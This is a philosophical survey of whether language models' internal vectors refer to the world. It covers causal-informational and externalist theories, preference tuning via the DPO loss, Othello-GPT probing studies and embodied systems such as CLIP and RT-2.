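The theory makes reference depend on a system's past, which has an odd consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose parameters happen to match a trained chatbot's exactly. No one could tell the two apart in conversation, but the theory implies that the untrained model's states refer to nothing until further training gives it a history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, just as defenders of such theories usually accept the same conclusion about a human duplicate created by a lightning strike in a swamp. They argue that nothing in the untrained model's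 past determines which of its outputs are successes and which are failures. Anyone who thinks reference should affect what a system can do will find this hard to believe.

### Enriched uranium

For language models, the information condition is the easier one to meet. People who deal with dogs write about dogs, and training on that text changes the model's vectors, so a causal chain runs from dogs to the vectors. Word order can also reflect the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"). Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller assumed.

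The chain connecting a language model's internal states to the world passes through other people, as do many of the chains behind human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about enriched uranium. On this view, a language model is another link in the chain by which people pass on information.

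*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that any reference a model obtains this way is derivative, because it comes through content that humans have grounded. But a state can get its meaning from other people without depending on them to interpret it. A student may get her concept of uranium from her chemistry teacher, but her thoughts would still be about uranium if he forgot all his chemistry.

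Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory owes its credibility to cases of animals in close contact with what they represent. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, whereas a model's only connection to flies comes through people who have seen them. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models' complete dependence on humans makes them substantially different from organisms, but they do not think it rules out reference.

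A bigger difficulty is that the information condition is too easy to meet. A vector that responds to "uranium" carries information about uranium, but it also carries information, probably more reliably, about the word and what people tend to write near it. Text about dragons affects a model's vectors too, although no dragon caused any of that text. The causal chain therefore doesn't determine whether a state is about a metal or a word. That depends on which of the information it carries is the reason training preserved it.

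### Can grounding be indirect all the way down?

Harnad (2023) replied to the preprint, after skimming it, in *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog Skywritings. An anonymous correspondent had suggested that language models are like blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that blind people understand these descriptions through words they have grounded in their own experience, for example by touching things. Indirect grounding, through descriptions, requires a learner to have grounded some words directly, and he now put the number at around 1,000. A model trained only on text has grounded none, so it can only connect words to other words.

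The uranium example shows that any one concept can depend on testimony, but not that all of a system's concepts could do so at once. Someone who has never seen uranium may have read that it is a heavy, radioactive metal, but she has lifted heavy things and touched metal.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the chain does end in direct contact with the world, through the people who wrote the text. On their theory, a vector's relations to other vectors are not what make it about horses, so it does not matter that the definitions are circular. But the people who wrote Harnad's Chinese dictionary had also seen horses, and that does not help a learner who has only the dictionary. A causal chain back to horses is therefore not enough, and the reply works only if the model's states also have the function of carrying information about horses.

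The two sides also ask different questions. Harnad writes that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means. He asks whether words mean something *to* the model, which he thinks requires the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. A model that only receives text fails this standard, and Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that. They ask whether a state can be about dogs in a system that could not recognise one. To show that it cannot, Harnad needs the further premise that every system must do some direct grounding of its own. The dictionary example makes this premise plausible as a condition on understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside.

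He also denies that moving from symbols to vectors changes anything, because a computer calculates with vectors by manipulating symbols whose shapes are arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the vectors themselves are not arbitrary, since training places words with similar uses close together. That is true, but by their own classification it provides only relational grounding.

### Words with a history

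Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer a rival account that does not rely on internal states. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. But Luke's message is still about Peano, which is why it is false.

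Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This is an example of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Similarly, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" they refer to elms because they defer to experts who can.

A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read would receive the name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models receive more than form, because the text has its history whether or not the model can find out about it. Whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have a decisive argument that it does, but they find the obvious objections unconvincing. For example, membership may require drawing some of the usual inferences, such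 as that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at connections between words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires the intention to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about reference or communities. They leave open whether models have even this minimal intention. Kripke's example shows that a new intention can change what a name refers to, but it is less clear that a name loses its reference when the speaker has no intention at all.

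Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. They expect most people to accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If it does, a system can refer even when its only contact with the world is through text, contrary to what Harnad holds. But Izzy has a human brain with its own evolutionary history, and he wants to get out, so the case does not show whether text alone is enough for reference.

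### Photocopiers and Marion Starlight

Even if this account is right, it doesn't solve the vector grounding problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the machine made it by accident. The words inherit their reference from the author's original, but nothing inside the photocopier is about Shakespeare. A model's words could refer in the same way without any of its vectors referring to anything.

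Lederman and Mahowald argue that the idea can be extended to new sentences. A program that picks words at random could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by a fluke, so they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. A language model produces intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. They think this dependence is enough for the model's new sentences to inherit a meaning from the sentences it was trained on.

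New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it has no history of referring to him. In a second case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which, like their names, did not exist until the model made them.

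The user who asked for the name may intend it to refer to whomever the description fits, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the request. They also doubt that the intentions of readers, of the model's makers or of the people who gave feedback in training can explain all such cases. They suggest an explanation based on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If this view is correct and such attributions explain GPT-4's behaviour well, the model can itself intend "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. However, many philosophers reject interpretationism.

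Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory suggests another explanation. Suppose text about Robespierre has given the model an internal state that refers to him, and that state leads the model to write "Marion Starlight". The new name can then refer to Robespierre because the state does. In the picture example, the state would carry information about characters the model has just written, and it would need to have the function of tracking whatever the current text describes. This explanation doesn't require an earlier use of the name or an intention, but it does require that training has given the model states with these functions.

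## Can training on text or on human feedback supply reference?

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. The first is a causal connection to the world, which a language model can have through text. The second is that training must have kept an internal state because it carries information about the thing it refers to. Their main argument that language models meet the second condition rests on preference tuning, in which judges compare a model's answers partly by whether they are true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because of a fact about Australia, not a pattern in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if training strengthens certain states because they help the model give true answers, those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts, and misrepresent the facts when they lead the model to a false answer.

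### How preference tuning changes an answer

Early versions of preference tuning trained a second network to predict the judges' preferences, then trained the language model to please that network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second network is unnecessary. Their method adjusts the language model directly, by reducing this loss for each pair of answers:

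loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here w is the answer the judge preferred and l is the one the judge rejected. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before tuning. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far tuning can move the model from its starting point.

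Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.3 and all other answers together 0.2. The judge prefers "Canberra". Before the first update π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training then raises the probability of "Canberra", say to 0.5, and lowers that of "Sydney" to 0.3. The logarithms are now 0.51 for "Canberra" and −0.51 for "Sydney". With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.102, and the loss falls to 0.643.

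Rafailov and colleagues describe a use of preference tuning that supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. A model should learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the topic. Pre-training exposes the model to both the misconception and the correct answer, and preference tuning can teach it which one to give.

### The fact or the judge's opinion?

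Nothing in the formula refers to Australia. If the judge believes that Sydney is the capital, equally strong updates in the other direction raise the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.69 and lower that of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.15, and the loss falls by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues model a judge's choices as depending on a hidden score for each answer. That score may reflect truth, but it may also reflect a confident tone or agreement with the judge's politics.

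Even if judges preferred the true answer, it doesn't follow that training kept the model's internal states because they track the fact. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof by responding to small movements that his questioners made without noticing. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. His trainer had rewarded correct answers, but Hans had learned to track the questioner.

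Coelho Mollo and Millière could correctly reply that judges usually believe Canberra is the capital because it is, so the fact helps to explain why training favoured the answer. But training still differs from the animal case. A frog that snaps at a shadow gets no fly, whatever anyone thinks of its performance, whereas a model that gives a false answer is still rewarded if the judge believes it.

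How well human feedback selects for tracking the facts depends on how judges evaluate the answers. If they look up the answers, they will seldom approve false ones, and it is reasonable to say that training selects for tracking the facts. If they go by their impressions, it is more natural to say that training selects for what people find convincing. Developers can also replace the judge with a direct test, for example by running the code a model has written and rewarding the model if the program works.

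The argument also has a coverage problem, because judges compare answers to a limited number of questions, and a state that carries information about uranium may never have affected any of those answers. Preference tuning might then strengthen only a general tendency to give the answer that the model's existing states favour. In that case, if those states are about uranium, it must be because of pre-training.

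### Is preference tuning too marginal?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd for preference tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", to be what gives language models meaning. GPT-3 wrote impressive text before any such tuning, and it outperformed earlier models fine-tuned for particular tasks. These abilities, which come from pre-training, are why people ask whether language models mean anything.

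Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states mean anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Some very simple animals have internal states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive results without having any such states. They argue that preference tuning matters because it introduces a standard of correctness that depends on the world, even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

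This answers the objection as Grindrod states it, because a small change in a system's history can change what its parts are for. But the coverage problem remains, because the new standard has to apply to the particular states whose reference is in question.

Grindrod argues that chatbots' words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the models' internal states are about nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Steffen Koch's claim that a model's names refer through chains of communication running back through its training data, but allows that the model's outputs can still be true or false. Either view could be right about the words and still leave the vector grounding problem open.

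### What a board game shows about pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes supply reference. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, but a model with limited capacity cannot memorise all its training text. In some domains, the most efficient way to predict the text is to track whatever produced it. Training would then preserve the model's internal states that track it because of the information they carry.

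Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. A player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens on D3, the white disc on D4 turns black, and White can then play only on C3, C5 or E3. The transcript records only "D3". As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

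Othello-GPT was trained without the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Its 20 million training games contain roughly 1.2 billion moves, so it could hardly have stored them all.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small separate classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal vectors. The probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, is enough if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it apparently encodes the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

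A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Both teams therefore also changed the internal vectors and checked the predictions. After D3, for example, one could add a vector that changes E4 from "yours" to "mine". On a real board, that change would make E3 illegal for White and C4 legal. If the network relies on its internal board, its predictions should change in the same way, even though the transcript is the same. Such interventions did shift its predictions to fit the altered board.

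Later studies make it unlikely that this was peculiar to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour, so the same transcript can lead to two different boards. The networks still used largely the same internal code for the board in both games. A probe trained on one game could alter the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe. The researchers also found a mechanism in the middle layers that controls which rules the network applies when a transcript fits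 both games.

In another variant, they kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. At first the directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. The network had learned the same board structure under both sets of names.

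### Is the board part of the world?

These networks meet many of the theory's conditions. They have internal states that carry information about the board and affect predictions, and training plausibly kept those states for that reason. There is also a standard of error, because the network may predict an illegal move if such a state encodes the wrong colour for square D4.

But a board is an unusual thing to refer to, because the moves and the rules completely determine the position. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated property of the transcript. Chawla and colleagues generated their games with a program, so no physical board was involved. One could describe the network as having learned the grammar of a language whose sentences are lists of moves. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, and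 expects it to predict that language well too. Such a model would presumably also develop states that track the language's hidden rules.

One can reply that an Othello position is an abstract object even when people play with wooden discs, so a state that tracks the position has nothing else to track. This seems reasonable for games, but it does not extend to uranium or elections, because no amount of text makes it true that somebody won an election. Othello-GPT therefore shows that prediction can select for states that track something the text never mentions, but not that these states can be about things that exist independently of the text.

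Ordinary text also differs from Othello transcripts in containing falsehoods. If a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", pre-training rewards the model for predicting "Sydney". Othello transcripts contain only legal moves, so tracking the board never conflicts with predicting the text. In ordinary text, tracking the facts often conflicts with predicting the next word, and a model that predicts well must also track what people wrongly believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore sensibly restrict the argument to limited domains.

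### Two models with the same weights

Both arguments rely on a model's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that "Swamp LLM", a hypothetical untrained model whose weights match a trained chatbot's by chance, lacks reference. They add that even brief further training would begin to supply reference.

In a second case, two models have identical weights, but one went through pre-training and preference tuning, while the other happened to reach those weights through pre-training alone. If the argument from pre-training is correct, both models have whatever reference pre-training supplies. But where states in the first model refer only because of preference tuning, the corresponding states in the second refer to nothing.

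A critic can object that this difference in history doesn't matter, because the two models give the same answers and altering the same state in both has the same result. In their 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves write that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when we intervene on their states. Once we know the weights, a model's history adds nothing to that prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that history explains why the states exist and which outputs count as errors, as it does for hearts. That is a real explanation, but someone who wants to know how a model works may not need it.

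### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same criterion to argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary if preference tuning or pre-training can supply reference to a text-only model. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider systems that have images or a body but lack the right kind of training.

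CLIP is a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. Training moved the vectors of a photograph and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. This links words to images, which is a limited form of sensorimotor grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to dogs, because its training rewarded only correct matches.

This is hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training, since next-token prediction also rewards only correct predictions. If efficient prediction can favour states that track what produced a text, efficient matching should favour states that track the common source of a photograph and its caption, such as a dog. CLIP therefore seems at least as good a candidate for reference as Othello-GPT.

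In the robotic system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions that a separate controller carries out. The language model learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so its states have the same functions as before. RT-2's developers, by contrast, took a model trained on images and text and trained it further to produce robot actions. That training favours states that help the robot do what the instruction asks, such as states that carry information about where a cup is. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can add to whatever reference the model already had, and mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as newer examples.

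A general-purpose language model could also control a simulated humanoid without further training. Its weights would stay the same however well it performed, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view the humanoid would add no lasting reference, just as the robot adds none in SayCan. But they suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions from examples in its prompt, and feedback during a task might work similarly.

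Harnad judges a system by what it can do, so success with real objects would count for more. In *Vector Grounding?* he wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided it came close to passing the total Turing test.

### Is the grounding only borrowed?

Cojocariu argues that none of this training solves the vector grounding problem. The world selects an animal's representations, since an animal that gets flies wrong goes hungry itself. Training a language model instead selects for good text, and human judges supply the standard of truth. A judge compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a signal about which text to produce. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from the judges.

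He also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but nothing in a language model changes when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where there is no breathable air outside. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what they write.

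Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The map is still about Earth there, so the comparison does not show that the model's states refer to nothing. Human thoughts can also refer to things without this kind of coupling to them, as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium do. Cojocariu could answer that these people have been coupled to other things, which would repeat Harnad's demand for some direct grounding.

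Cojocariu's point about borrowed standards is stronger, because he identifies the same gap between the fact and the judge's opinion. But a standard that comes from someone else can still give a state a function. A sniffer dog works for treats and has no use for explosives, yet its trained response has the function of indicating them. It has that function because the handler knows where the explosives are and rewards the dog only for finding them. If he rewarded it whenever he had a hunch, it would learn to respond to his cues, as the horse Clever Hans did. The best answer to Cojocariu is therefore training in which the reward depends on the facts, such as whether a program runs or a robot picks up the cup.

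Cojocariu would not accept that answer, because he holds that grounding begins with an organism's lived experience and that words attach to it afterwards. On his account, adding a camera to a model does not help, because the model would still be processing large batches of data in parallel rather than encountering things one at a time and caring about them. He may be right about what it takes for a word to mean something to somebody. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a state can be about something, and Cojocariu gives no independent reason why that should require experience.
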